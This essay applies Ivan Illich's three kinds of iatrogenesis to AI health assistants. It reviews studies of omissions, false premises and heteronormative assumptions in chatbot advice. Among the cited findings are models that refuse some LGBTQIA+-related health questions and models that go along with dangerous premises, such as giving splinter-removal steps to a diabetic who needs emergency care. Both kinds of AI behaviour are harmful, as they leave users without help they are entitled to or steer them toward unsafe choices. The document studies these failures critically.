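# Illich's three kinds of iatrogenesis as a way to classify harm from accurate but biased AI health advice

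## What did Illich mean by clinical, social and cultural iatrogenesis?

Iatrogenesis is harm that medicine causes. Doctors mostly use the word for things like a drug's side effects or an infection caught in hospital. In the mid-1970s the social critic Ivan Illich gave it a much wider meaning, distinguishing clinical, social and cultural iatrogenesis. Only the clinical kind happens to patients in the usual sense. Social iatrogenesis harms whole populations through the way a society organises its health care, and cultural iatrogenesis harms them through what people come to believe about pain and death.

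Illich had doctors and hospitals in mind. Whether his typology also fits software that gives health advice is a newer question, and one kind of case makes it hard to answer. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should worry about sexually transmitted infections after sex without a condom. The answer explains that chlamydia often causes no symptoms, that condoms lower the risk, and that an untreated infection can leave a woman infertile. All of this is correct, but the answer assumes that his partner is a woman, and the man is gay. It does not mention sex between men or HIV, so it gives him no reason to get tested for HIV, and he does not.

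The chatbot in this story is an AI health assistant that answers the public's health questions using a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it). The problem is its framing, meaning what an answer takes for granted, puts first, stresses or leaves out, as distinct from whether its statements are true. The framing here is heteronormative, which means it treats heterosexual people and practices as the default.

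The man may turn out to have HIV and learn of it two years late, even though the assistant told him nothing false. Has the assistant harmed him? If so, does the harm belong with wrong doses and botched operations, or is it more diffuse? Illich is a reasonable source of terms for such cases because mistakes were never his main concern.

### Illich and his book

Illich (1926–2002) was a Catholic priest. Social Science Space's *Pandemic Nemesis Illich Reconsidered* (2024) recounts how clashes with the church hierarchy led him to resign from active priesthood, and how his writing on education, community and nature influenced later Green thought. By the 1970s he was running a research centre in Cuernavaca, Mexico. He attacked compulsory schooling in *Deschooling Society* (1971) before he turned to medicine, and in both cases he argued that an institution grows until it defeats its own purpose.

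Illich was the first to bring existing terms such as iatrogenesis and medicalisation together in one critique, according to Evans (2024) in *Ivan Illich's Medical Nemesis at 50*, a general practitioner's look back at the book. In a footnote, Illich credited the idea of levels to Ralph Audy. In 1970, Audy had sorted the maladies that medicine produces into those from diagnosis and treatment, those linked to social and psychological attitudes, and those that follow from programmes to control or eradicate disease.

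Illich first published the argument as an article in *The Lancet* in 1974, then as a book whose terms changed between editions. The first edition, *Medical Nemesis* (1975), was published in London and ran to 183 pages. An April 1975 review in The New York Review of Books described it as explicitly a first draft, on which Illich was inviting comments for a fuller American version. That version came out in New York as the revised *Medical Nemesis* (1976) and in London as *Limits to Medicine* (1976), which ran to 294 pages. The revised text gives the three definitions in their settled form. (Some writers, including Evans, date the book to 1974. Library records give 1975, though Illich remembered writing it in 1974 in his 1990s essay *Death Undefeated*.)

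### The three definitions

Clinical iatrogenesis is closest to the ordinary medical use of the term. In *Medical Nemesis*, it covers every clinical condition "for which remedies, physicians, or hospitals are the pathogens". One of Illich's examples is an antibiotic that upsets the bacteria normally living in a patient's body, so that a more resistant organism moves in and causes a second infection. Citing a 1967 paper by Abraham Bergman and Stanley Stamm, he also wrote that treatment for heart disease they did not have had disabled more children than were then getting effective treatment for real heart disease. (The sentence he quoted from the paper makes a slightly different comparison, between the disability from imagined heart disease and the disability from actual heart disease.) Bergman and Stamm were describing people who think they have a disease, or whose families and doctors think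 so. Even without any drug treatment, belief in the diagnosis can be enough to keep a healthy child from playing sports. This is the closest Illich's clinical examples come to harm from information, though the information was false.

In the second part of *Medical Nemesis*, Illich used "social iatrogenesis" for damage that reaches people through "a sociopolitical mode of transmission", without requiring an encounter between a doctor and a patient. The term covers all impairments to health that stem from social and economic changes made attractive, possible or necessary by "the institutional shape health care has taken". He listed many ways this can happen, including stress, new and painful needs, a lower tolerance for discomfort, and the loss of any right to look after oneself. In his plainest example, hospitals take over birth, sickness and death, and houses and families stop being places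 where any of these can happen. A person who would rather be ill at home then finds that nothing there is ready for it.

A second example comes from Mexican drugstores. Illich wrote that when medicines were scarce there, they came with a leaflet that described them. By the mid-1970s medicines were more plentiful and more dangerous, and a standard note, "on prescription", had replaced the leaflet. Illich thought that this advice to consult a doctor persuaded buyers that they were not competent to judge the danger, in countries where there were too few doctors to consult. So most people went on taking the drugs as haphazardly as before and knew less about them. On Illich's account, the note does harm even though it is accurate and even prudent, because it replaced information about the drugs and undermines buyers' confidence in their own judgment.

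Teagarden (2017), annotating *Limits to Medicine* for a medical humanities database, reads social iatrogenesis mainly as an effect of standardisation. On this reading, it harms people whose idea of illness or preferences about treatment do not match what the standard package assumes. Illich's own words allow a broader reading, though Teagarden's rests on his phrase about health care becoming "a standardized item".

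Illich thought cultural iatrogenesis was the worst of the three kinds. According to the third part of *Medical Nemesis*, it sets in when medicine "saps the will of people to suffer their reality". Illich argued that every traditional culture gives its members ways to make pain tolerable, sickness understandable and death meaningful, and that a person's health consists partly in being able to use them. Modern medicine instead tries to remove pain, sickness and death as if they were malfunctions. People who accept this approach lose the older skills and have no other way to cope when medicine fails to remove the pain, as it often must.

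The examples here are about language and manners. Illich noted that the word "suffering" had become almost useless for naming a realistic human response because it now called up superstition, sadomasochism, or the condescension of the rich towards the poor. He also claimed that an ambulance siren in Chile could by itself end the habit of helping a neighbour in an entire town. Teagarden classifies this as cultural iatrogenesis, reasoning that professional medicine has pushed aside a community's own response. Illich described a similar case in a later chapter without labelling it. Aztec massage, he wrote, relieves many people who will no longer admit that it does because they believe it is out of date.

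Social and cultural iatrogenesis are similar, and Illich's examples sometimes blur the distinction he insisted on. Social iatrogenesis removes the things in people's surroundings that let them cope. Cultural iatrogenesis affects the people themselves. They might have a midwife, a room and enough time for a birth outside hospital, but still be unable to imagine it as anything but reckless.

Illich first called cultural iatrogenesis "structural". The New York Review of Books, working from the first edition, wrote of "social" and "structural" iatrogenesis, as did Navarro (1975) in *The Industrialization of Fetishism or the Fetishism of Industrialization*, a critique that blamed capitalism where Illich had blamed industry. Navarro quoted the first edition's definitions. Iatrogenesis was clinical when medical care caused pain, sickness and death, social when health policies strengthened an industrial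 order that breeds dependency and ill health, and structural when "medically sponsored behaviour and delusions" restricted people's autonomy by undermining their competence to grow up, care for one another and age. The third part of the 1976 edition is titled "Cultural Iatrogenesis", but the concept seems to have stayed the same. Navarro quoted, as an account of structural iatrogenesis, a phrase about destroying people's potential to deal with their weakness and vulnerability "in a personal and autonomous way", and nearly the same words introduce cultural iatrogenesis in the revised book. "Structural" in a text from 1975 therefore means roughly what "cultural" means in later texts, rather than having its usual sociological sense of something to do with institutions.

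Even readers who knew the definitions did not always classify harms the same way. In one of the book's best-known passages, Illich complains of a nationwide addiction to therapeutic relationships, and adds that people's belief that they cannot cope with illness unaided does more damage than doctors do by pressing treatment on them. In the year the book appeared, Navarro treated this as social iatrogenesis, while the New York Review of Books treated the same addiction as an aspect of structural iatrogenesis, the third category. Illich kept the passage in the revised edition and placed it in the part on social iatrogenesis, which supports Navarro. But the reviewer's reading is reasonable, because the third category covers beliefs like this one. Anyone who wants to use the typology as a classification has to account for this kind of disagreement.

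### Medicalisation, radical monopoly and nemesis

Three further ideas explain how Illich thought the harms come about. The first is medicalisation, the process by which people come to define and manage a part of life as a medical matter. Illich used spending as one measure of it. Before 1950 a typical American worker spent less than a month's income a year on medical services, and by the mid-1970s the figure was between five and seven weeks' earnings. He also wrote that medicine turns people into patients simply because they have reached an "age of risk", such as the months before birth or the menopause, even if they aren't ill. Life becomes a series of such periods, each with its own check-ups and supervisors. He thought that drugs could medicalise a society even if it had few doctors. He also held that medicine, like law and religion, decides what counts as normal.

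Medicalisation can become what Illich called a radical monopoly, which leaves people unable to do for themselves what an institution supplies. In an ordinary monopoly, everyone who wants a certain good must buy it from one seller. Illich's standard illustration is traffic. A car maker with no competitors has an ordinary monopoly, but in cities laid out around cars, cars have a radical monopoly, whichever company makes them, because nobody can get anywhere on foot. Medicine gains a radical monopoly when caring for one another and treating oneself become offences, or when people no longer know how to do either. Adding competitors does not break a radical monopoly, because a second or cheaper hospital leaves people just as unable to manage without a hospital.

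The third idea, nemesis, gives the book its title. In Greek myth, Nemesis was the divine vengeance that fell on mortals who reached for what belonged to the gods, and Illich saw the same presumption in trying to engineer health. When medicine causes harm, people respond with new devices, procedures or management that are also medical, and these cause harm in turn. He compared the process to fighting pollution with equipment that pollutes. His clearest example is the malpractice suit. Patients sue over injuries, doctors start treating patients in ways meant to avoid suits, and Illich suspected that this self-protection had come to do more damage than any other single cause of clinical iatrogenesis.

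Evans describes the three forms of iatrogenesis as making up the loop together. Illich's wording is slightly different, in that a remedy at any one level tends to set off its own loop. On his version, we can speak of nemesis whenever the cure for one kind of damage produces more damage, without having to show that clinical harm leads to social harm and social harm to cultural harm. This is also why he called iatrogenesis "medically irreversible". He thought it could still be reversed by a revival of lay people's will to care for themselves, with political and legal limits on the professional monopoly.

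Illich did not think that all medicine leads to this. In the chapter of *Medical Nemesis* on what he called counterproductivity, he accepted that sanitation, vaccination, first aid, basic dental and medical care and some well-chosen complex services could all belong to a culture of self-care. He argued that intervention may strengthen people's ability to cope up to a certain intensity, but that beyond it the institution deprives society of what it was meant to provide. He gave no number for that intensity in the chapter, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure it.

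### Harm without error

Evans remarks that health workers now use "iatrogenic" as a synonym for doctors' errors, but dictionaries define it more broadly. *Iatrogenesis in the Context of Residential Dementia Care* quotes *Merriam-Webster*, which applies the term to an illness or injury that a doctor or treatment "inadvertently" induces. *Taber's Medical Dictionary* applies it to any injury or illness that occurs because of medical care. Neither definition requires that anyone did anything wrong, and Illich's did not either. His summary of the clinical category includes "approved" contacts with the medical system as well as "mistaken, callous, or contraindicated" ones. He also recorded a narrower sense of iatrogenic disease that excludes error and counts only illness resulting from sound, professionally recommended treatment.

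Illich wrote that most of the damage modern doctors inflict falls outside what the law counts as malpractice. American patients were filing between 12,000 and 15,000 malpractice suits a year, but a court could find against a doctor only for breaking the medical code, performing a treatment incompetently, or neglecting a duty out of greed or laziness. Most of the damage, he wrote, happens in "the ordinary practice of well-trained men and women" who defer to the prevailing judgment and procedure of their profession, though they know, or ought to know, what harm they do. He tied this to doctors' change from artisans who treated people they knew to technicians who applied scientific rules to classes of patients. In such a system, he thought, negligence starts to look like random human error, callousness starts to look like scientific detachment, and a moral question becomes a technical one.

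Illich gave weak evidence for his claim that ordinary practice does more harm than malpractice. His footnote cites two articles on malnutrition among hospital patients, which show that a harmful routine can go unnoticed but do not measure what share of harm comes from such routines. His best numbers come from research hospitals, where, by the study he cited, one patient in five acquired an iatrogenic disease. Half of those episodes were complications of drug therapy, and one in ten came from diagnostic procedures. But a drug complication can follow from the wrong dose or the right one, and the figures as Illich gave them do not separate the two. The claim may well be true, and its defenders can fairly reply that a system that records only malpractice will never count the harm from ordinary practice.

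The typology does not depend on the claim about proportions. It needs only the weaker point, which is part of the definition, that harm from practice the profession approves is fully iatrogenic. The case of the man who did not test therefore stays within clinical iatrogenesis, the first and narrowest of Illich's categories, even if every sentence he read was correct and in line with accepted guidance. The accuracy of those sentences would be a good defence for the developer against a charge of error, and perhaps in court, but the test for this category is whether the remedy, the physician or the hospital made someone ill.

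## How can health advice be accurate and still be biased?

A reviewer checks an answer for accuracy by asking whether each statement in it is true. The answer about sexually transmitted infections in the opening example passes this check but still fails the man who asked. To describe what went wrong, we also need to consider whether the answer is complete, whether the user can act on it, and what it leads the user to infer.

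An answer is complete when it contains what the particular user needs to decide what to do, so the same paragraph about chlamydia can be complete for one man and incomplete for another. An answer is actionable when the user can tell from it what to do and when. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chatbots answer medical questions, gave the bare advice to see a doctor one of the two worst scores for actionability. It gave the best score to advice with a threshold, such as seeking care if symptoms last more than 48 hours or a fever passes 38.5°C. Illich made a similar complaint about the "on prescription" note in Mexican drugstores, from which buyers learned only that they should ask a doctor.

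Too much advice can be as hard to act on as too little. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on how soon to seek care, describes long replies to vague symptoms that mix self-care, emergency warnings and follow-up questions. Each part may be relevant, but the user still doesn't know whether to rest or call an ambulance. Advice can also be correct but impossible for some people to follow. *ChatGPT-Generated Advice on Sun Protection and Skin Cancer Prevention* gives the example of sunscreens that people in some places cannot get.

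The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that listeners routinely take more from a remark than its words mean, because they assume the speaker is trying to be helpful. If a friend tells you that some of the guests have left, you conclude that others are still there, though the sentence would be true even if everyone had gone. Grice called this a conversational implicature, and leaving something out can produce one too. When a pharmacist names three side effects, the customer assumes these are the ones to worry about. In the same way, the man who reads a confident answer that doesn't mention HIV concludes that HIV is not a serious concern for him. He now believes something false that the assistant never stated.

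Researchers differ on whether an answer that omits something still counts as accurate. Xu and colleagues never lowered an accuracy score for an omission. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions*, did so if the omission made the main conclusion misleading. Xu and colleagues' rule fits the defence a developer would probably offer, that every sentence was true. Under that rule, advice is accurate but biased if all its statements are true but its selection of facts, emphasis or assumptions serve some groups of users worse than others. An answer that omits the same fact for everyone may be poor, but it is biased in this sense only if some groups need that fact more.

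### Omission

The simplest way for accurate advice to be biased is by omission, and recent chatbots still leave out important information. In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues put 15 common questions about rectal prolapse, in which the rectum slips out of its normal position, to five chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Specialists rated 69 of the 75 answers fully accurate and found no harmful recommendation in any of them. But the specialists had listed critical safety information in advance for ten of the questions, and six of the 50 answers to those questions left some of it out. This 12% is only a rough figure because the study covered one condition and used one answer per question from each chatbot.

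Health advice can be more accurate when it is less complete. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* compared Microsoft's Copilot with Google's Gemini. Both were highly accurate, but Copilot's median answer contained 61.1% of the relevant information and Gemini's contained 73.8%. Both chatbots were most accurate on the question they answered least completely, about precautions to take with the drug. An answer that gives only a few safe generalities has few chances to be wrong.

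Doctors also leave things out. In the studies covered by *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, raters often judged chatbot answers more complete or helpful than physicians' answers, especially on general medical questions. So when a chatbot omits a fact, the user might not have learned it from a doctor either.

All these scores also depend on someone's list of what a good answer contains. For rectal prolapse, specialists can base the list on a clinical guideline. But if the people who write a list for sexual health assume the user is heterosexual, an answer that never mentions sex between men will get full marks for completeness, and the gap may go unnoticed until someone audits advice to LGBTQ+ users. Benchmarks that count omissions as harm have the same weakness because they also need a list.

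### False premises

A presupposition is something a question takes for granted. Asking for the symptoms of a disease presupposes that the disease exists, and a literal answer that lists the symptoms seems to confirm it. In *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested for this in Google's AI Overviews (the summaries that appear above its search results) and in Perplexity, an AI search engine. Both use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they find web pages and write an answer from them. Developers promote the method as a way to reduce invented facts.

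The researchers picked 13 diagnoses that the medical literature treats as controversial. Both services mentioned the controversy in every answer when the researchers searched for a diagnosis by name, but when they searched for its symptoms, AI Overviews mentioned it in 56% of cases and Perplexity in 69%. Both services could evidently find the information, but they often left it out for the users who most need it, those who already assume that the diagnosis is sound.

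Those systems date from early 2025, and 13 diagnoses is a small number. Newer models seem to be much better at noticing a false premise. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that no leading model tested, including GPT-4o, corrected false premises in questions about cancer more than 30% of the time. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) used 100 real questions from a Reddit forum where clinicians reply to the public. In each case, a clinician had corrected the premise and redirected the question instead of answering it as asked. GPT-5 challenged at least one false assumption in 88% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.5 in 78%. The two tests used different questions, so they give only a rough idea of the improvement.

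Even when the models noticed the premise, GPT-5 supplied what the user had asked for in 73% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 60%. In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe, which has turned red, and she asks how best to take out a splinter. She needs to go to an emergency department. GPT-5 warned her that infections develop quickly in diabetic feet and told her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, but then explained how to approach the removal safely. Physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 did correct the premise and found that the correction took up 5% of the text or less in three of them.

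Sambara and colleagues counted any such instructions as going along with the premise, even next to a clear warning, so their figures may overstate the danger. But lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main problem. When the researchers gave the models a list of the false assumptions in each question, GPT-5 still went along with them in 60% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 33%.

In the opening example, the assistant introduced the false premise by assuming that the man's partner was a woman. A test built on users' misconceptions would miss this, because his question was reasonable and contained nothing to correct. He would have to notice the assumption himself and object to it, when he may not want to tell the assistant that he is gay.

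### Facts cut off from their context

Wong and colleagues also searched for the complications of 28 medical procedures. Only 4% of AI Overviews answers and 5% of Perplexity answers gave any statistics on how often complications occur, and 6% and 10% mentioned the benefits of the procedure. A list of the possible complications of a breast biopsy may be entirely correct, but without base rates (how often each complication occurs among all patients), readers can easily mistake a rare complication for a likely one.

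Sometimes the missing context is which patients a statement applies to. When asked about whether to have a double mastectomy, Google's summary stated that many patients choose one for personal reasons, such as wanting to keep the cancer from coming back. According to the page it cited, the operation is no better at prevention than less invasive surgery, except for high-risk patients with certain genetic mutations. A search for HIV risk factors produced text suggesting that certain ethnicities are inherently risky. The statistics behind such a sentence may be right, but without context, readers can mistake a difference in how common HIV is for a fact about the people themselves, which harms the group described in particular.

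In other cases it is hard to tell missing context from plain error. In January 2026 Android Authority reported that a Guardian investigation had found AI Overviews giving standard ranges for liver tests without explaining that they vary with age, sex and ethnicity. A single normal range is therefore right for only some readers. Google removed the summaries for certain searches, but slightly reworded searches could still bring them up, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

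The wording of a search can also affect which facts a user sees. Wong and colleagues asked AI Overviews and Perplexity why each procedure was safe and then why it was dangerous, and compared the web pages used for the two answers. On a scale from 0 (no pages in common) to 1 (the same pages), the average overlap was 0.16 for AI Overviews and 0.31 for Perplexity.

Later studies make this look like a smaller problem. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, examined 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care and found no evidence that the summaries echoed the positive or negative tone of the query. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.1, summaries of clinical trials and asked about each treatment in positive and negative terms, for example whether it works and whether it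 does not work. The paired answers agreed on what the evidence showed 72.0% of the time. But when the researchers asked the positive question twice, the answers agreed only 76.2% of the time, so most of the inconsistency did not come from the positive or negative wording. The wording had a larger effect in conversations where the user kept pressing the same view. Yun and colleagues also held the sources fixed, whereas in the earlier study the wording changed which pages the services drew on.

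One could object that a search service should return what people ask for, since a patient who looks up complications may already know the benefits and may find unrequested context patronising. Wong and colleagues replied that people tend to search for support for what they already believe, and that good health literacy only partly protects them. The objection seems stronger for tools that researchers and clinicians use than for an assistant open to everyone.

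### Thinner answers for some users

The mechanisms described so far can affect any user, but the advice becomes biased when they affect some groups more often. MIRA tests for one such difference. Xu and colleagues started from 60 low-risk questions, such as who can have the HPV vaccine and how to follow up a thyroid nodule. They worded each question in eight ways by combining language (English or Chinese), style (formal or colloquial), and signs of high or low health literacy (roughly, how well someone can understand and use health information). They put each wording into three question formats. Each format had a neutral version, a version that cited a medical authority, and a version in which the user acknowledged that the chatbot was not a doctor, for a total of 4,320 prompts.

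The high-literacy wording of the vaccine question uses phrases like "mechanism of immune protection", while a low-literacy version refers to the "9-type HPV shot" and how it helps protect the body.

The team gave every prompt to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B. The models answered all the questions and included hardly any disclaimers. Two medically trained team members checked 230 of the answers and found no factual errors. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored all 21,600 answers from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on completeness, actionability, and how much important information was lost in simplification.

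On that last measure, all five models gave worse answers to formal English questions with low-literacy wording than to the high-literacy versions, by 0.08 to 0.15 points. In a statistical model that pooled all the answers, low-literacy wording worsened completeness by about 0.10 points and actionability by about 0.08.

This gap is small. The best and worst models differed by almost 0.8 points on lost information, so the choice of chatbot mattered several times more than the literacy level of the wording. But the literacy gap ran in the same direction for every model, and it could affect many people. *CARE-Bench* cites a national survey in which 36% of American adults had basic or below-basic health literacy. Other wording differences did not follow this pattern. Four of the five models gave fuller answers to Chinese questions than to English ones, and colloquial style made no clear difference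 to completeness.

There are two reasons to be cautious about even this small effect. The first is that the scoring was automated. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found that language models were close to chance at telling complete medical answers from incomplete ones. Xu and colleagues gave their scoring model a checklist for each question, and its completeness scores matched human scores exactly in 83% of the cases they compared and never differed by more than a point. Random mistakes should mostly average out over thousands of answers, but a tendency to mark plain-language answers more harshly would not, and it could produce a gap this size by itself.

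The second reason is that the paired questions may not be quite equivalent. Someone who asks for a mechanism of immune protection has arguably asked for more detail than someone who asks how a shot helps. The researchers spot-checked the prompts to make sure the medical meaning stayed the same, but a model that answers the simpler question more simply may be giving the user what they wanted.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues added a prompt that told the models to adapt their language to the user but keep the medical content the same. Scores for lost information improved by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen, and slightly for GPT-5.4 and Llama, but got slightly worse for DeepSeek. In some of DeepSeek's answers, general next steps and warning signs had replaced the explanation of how the disease works. The scores are averages over all the prompts, so they show that most of the models became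 somewhat more informative, but not whether the gap between high- and low-literacy wording narrowed.

### From a good answer to a good decision

An assistant could do well on all these measures and still leave its users no better off. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They named conditions that might explain the case and chose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

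When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

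The researchers traced the loss to both what users told the chatbots and what they took from the replies. In 16 of 30 conversations they read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between such vague concerns and a usable description of the problem the "preformulation gap". Tests that begin with a complete case don't measure this gap. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as users went on to name one. They suggested 2.21 conditions on average, of which only about a third were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

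This is good evidence that a model's accuracy does not determine what happens to its user, but it does not isolate the effect of accurate advice, because the models also made mistakes in the conversations. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The participants were also only imagining that they had the symptoms, and the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, with models that are now old. The researchers expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would benefit.

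A more recent trial suggests that they can, if the developer designs the conversation for that purpose. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 802 American adults to a plain chatbot or to an assistant that followed a structured process to prepare them for a doctor's appointment. Both ran on the same language model. Clinicians who did not know which was which rated the structured assistant higher, and so did the users. The researchers work at Google and were testing the assistant in Google's app. They measured how ready people were for a visit and left clinical outcomes to future studies.

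The clinicians' ratings and the users' ratings in that trial did not correlate significantly. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between chatbots' answers to patients' questions, while ten laypeople rated all the chatbots about equally well. The groups were small, but the result makes sense, because users can judge whether an answer is clear much more easily than whether something is missing from it. The man in the opening example might well have rated his answer highly.

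## Do AI health assistants assume that their users are heterosexual?

The answer seems to depend on what the user has told them. The chatbots that researchers have tested usually take it into account when a user says that he is gay, and the common complaint is that they overemphasize it. There is very little evidence about what they assume when a user, like the man in the opening example, doesn't mention his orientation.

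### When the user states an identity

The most encouraging results come from a gay specialist nurse in Sweden who posed as a patient with prostate cancer. Christiansen (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbots as Digital Adjuncts for Sexual Health Information*, reports the answers he got from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Copilot and Gemini 2.0 Flash in February and March 2025. He began his first message with "I'm a 53-year-old gay man" and explained that he would have surgery or radiotherapy, probably with hormone treatment, and was worried about his sex life. He later asked whether he needed to consider anything specific as a gay man.

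All four chatbots used inclusive language and discussed sex between men explicitly. Claude distinguished receptive anal sex, which a patient can generally resume after healing, from insertive anal sex, which erection problems may affect more. ChatGPT mentioned "hookup culture", so it did not assume that the user was in a couple. Christiansen found no obviously made-up information, but some links to support groups were for the wrong country and led to Swedish Hospital Services, which is in the United States.

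One researcher ran a single session with each of four chatbots, all of which newer models have since replaced. He and his co-authors judged accuracy from their own clinical knowledge, without formal scoring. The main limit here is that he stated his orientation in both messages and asked for advice specific to it, so a chatbot would have had to ignore what he wrote to give a heteronormative answer. The study does suggest that these models could give advice on gay men's sexual health and would do so when asked. If an assistant leaves the subject out when nobody raises it, a lack of information or a reluctance to discuss sex is therefore probably not the whole reason.

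In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared answers to questions that did and did not state the writer's identity. They took 50 real questions about depression, anxiety, self-esteem and break-ups from an online counselling forum and used three versions of each: the original, one adding that the writer was straight, and one adding that the writer was gay, lesbian, bisexual, queer or transgender. In March 2026 they put every version to ChatGPT 5.3 three times, which gave 450 answers. The table shows the number of questions (out of 50) for which each behaviour appeared in at least one of the three runs.

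| Behaviour | No identity added | Straight | LGBTQIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the user's identity | 1 | 2 | 39 |
| Dwells on identity when the question does not call for it | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Treats the user unfairly because of identity | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Leaves the main concern unanswered | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refuses to answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ChatGPT gave broadly similar practical advice whether users said they were gay, said they were straight or gave no orientation, but its explanations differed more. When a gay man asked why he could no longer laugh, ChatGPT told him that many gay men use humour as a social shield. Nothing in his question suggested this, and ChatGPT did not bring up identity when a straight man or someone who gave no orientation asked the same question. When a straight person asked about the winter blues, ChatGPT mentioned orientation only in passing, to say that being straight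 made no difference to the strategies.

In one case the advice itself was worse. A lesbian mother asked how to help her daughter, who had severe depression and obsessive thinking. In all three runs, ChatGPT comforted the mother and gave practical strategies only if she asked for them. It did not do this when the same question omitted the word "lesbian".

ChatGPT took up the user's sexual orientation when a question opened with "I am a lesbian", but hardly ever when the user wrote "I identify as straight". Grice's point that helpful speakers usually mention things for a reason could justify treating the first statement as relevant, but it applies equally to the second. This difference is what one would expect if the model already treats users as straight, since being told so then adds nothing. It is only indirect evidence, because a human counsellor might react in the same way, and for good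 reasons. Discrimination affects many gay people's mental health, while few people are depressed because they are straight. A behaviour was also counted if it appeared in any of three runs, which makes it look more common than it would be in a single conversation.

Stated identities can also change what a model recommends. In April 2025 Omar and colleagues published a much larger test in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds but the same clinical details, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an announcement from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution. Across more than 1.7 million outputs, they found that the models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*,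 the models also recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups than for other groups.

Because the clinical details were held constant, the label must have caused the difference. But the sevenfold increase is hard to interpret without a base rate, because it could mean a rise from 1% of cases to 7% or from 10% to 70%. The cases also resembled a clinician's notes more than questions from the public.

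In *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025) worked with specialists in LGBTQIA+ health to write 38 prompts, including questions patients might ask. Twenty-one prompts mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and 17 did not. Most came in pairs, such as "Do lesbian women need Pap smears?" and "Do women need Pap smears?" The researchers gave the prompts to May 2024 versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o and a private Stanford system built on GPT-4.

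Depending on the model, medically trained reviewers rated 43% to 62% of answers inappropriate when the prompt mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity, and 47% to 65% when it did not. The models therefore did about equally badly in both cases. These rates are high partly because the reviewers were strict. They counted unwarranted vagueness and misleading omissions as faults, so some answers would have failed even though every statement in them was true.

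The models often got screening guidelines wrong, and when a prompt mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity, they also stereotyped patients and gave advice that made no sense. One model reasonably listed COVID-19 as a possible cause of a man's runny nose and cough, but justified it partly by his history of male partners. Another prompt about the same symptoms led to advice to "be honest" about them, but only when it called the man gay. Claude 3 Haiku refused to answer three of the 21 prompts that mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and none of the others.

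Chang and colleagues ran each prompt only once on models that are now more than two years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. Their prompts are more useful for separating cases where orientation should change the advice from cases where it should not. For example, a gay man may need different advice from other people about sexually transmitted infections, but not about a cold.

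### When the user says nothing

Some people will not tell an assistant that they are gay. *I had nobody to turn to*, a survey by Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), found that several LGBTQ+ participants were hesitant to do so. Other people may not think it relevant to a question about condoms. The assistant then has to answer without knowing the user's sexual orientation.

There is reason to expect AI health assistants to assume that their users are heterosexual, because in most of the text that language models learn from, a man's partner is a woman. *Reclaiming Power over AI* (Liem, Berry and Macapagal, 2024), a position paper, warns that heteronormative training data could bias the advice that queer teenagers get about HIV prevention, and calls the possible results "iatrogenic harms". It does not measure how often biased advice occurs.

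A model can also exaggerate the pattern in its data. If 95% of the couples in its training text are heterosexual, it may write about same-sex couples far less than 5% of the time. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, tested this by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse. When the opening words didn't give the nurse's gender, the model defaulted to a female nurse in a heterosexual relationship. When Rios-Sialer started the story with a male nurse, same-sex couples became more common, so the default seems to depend partly on stereotypes about the job.

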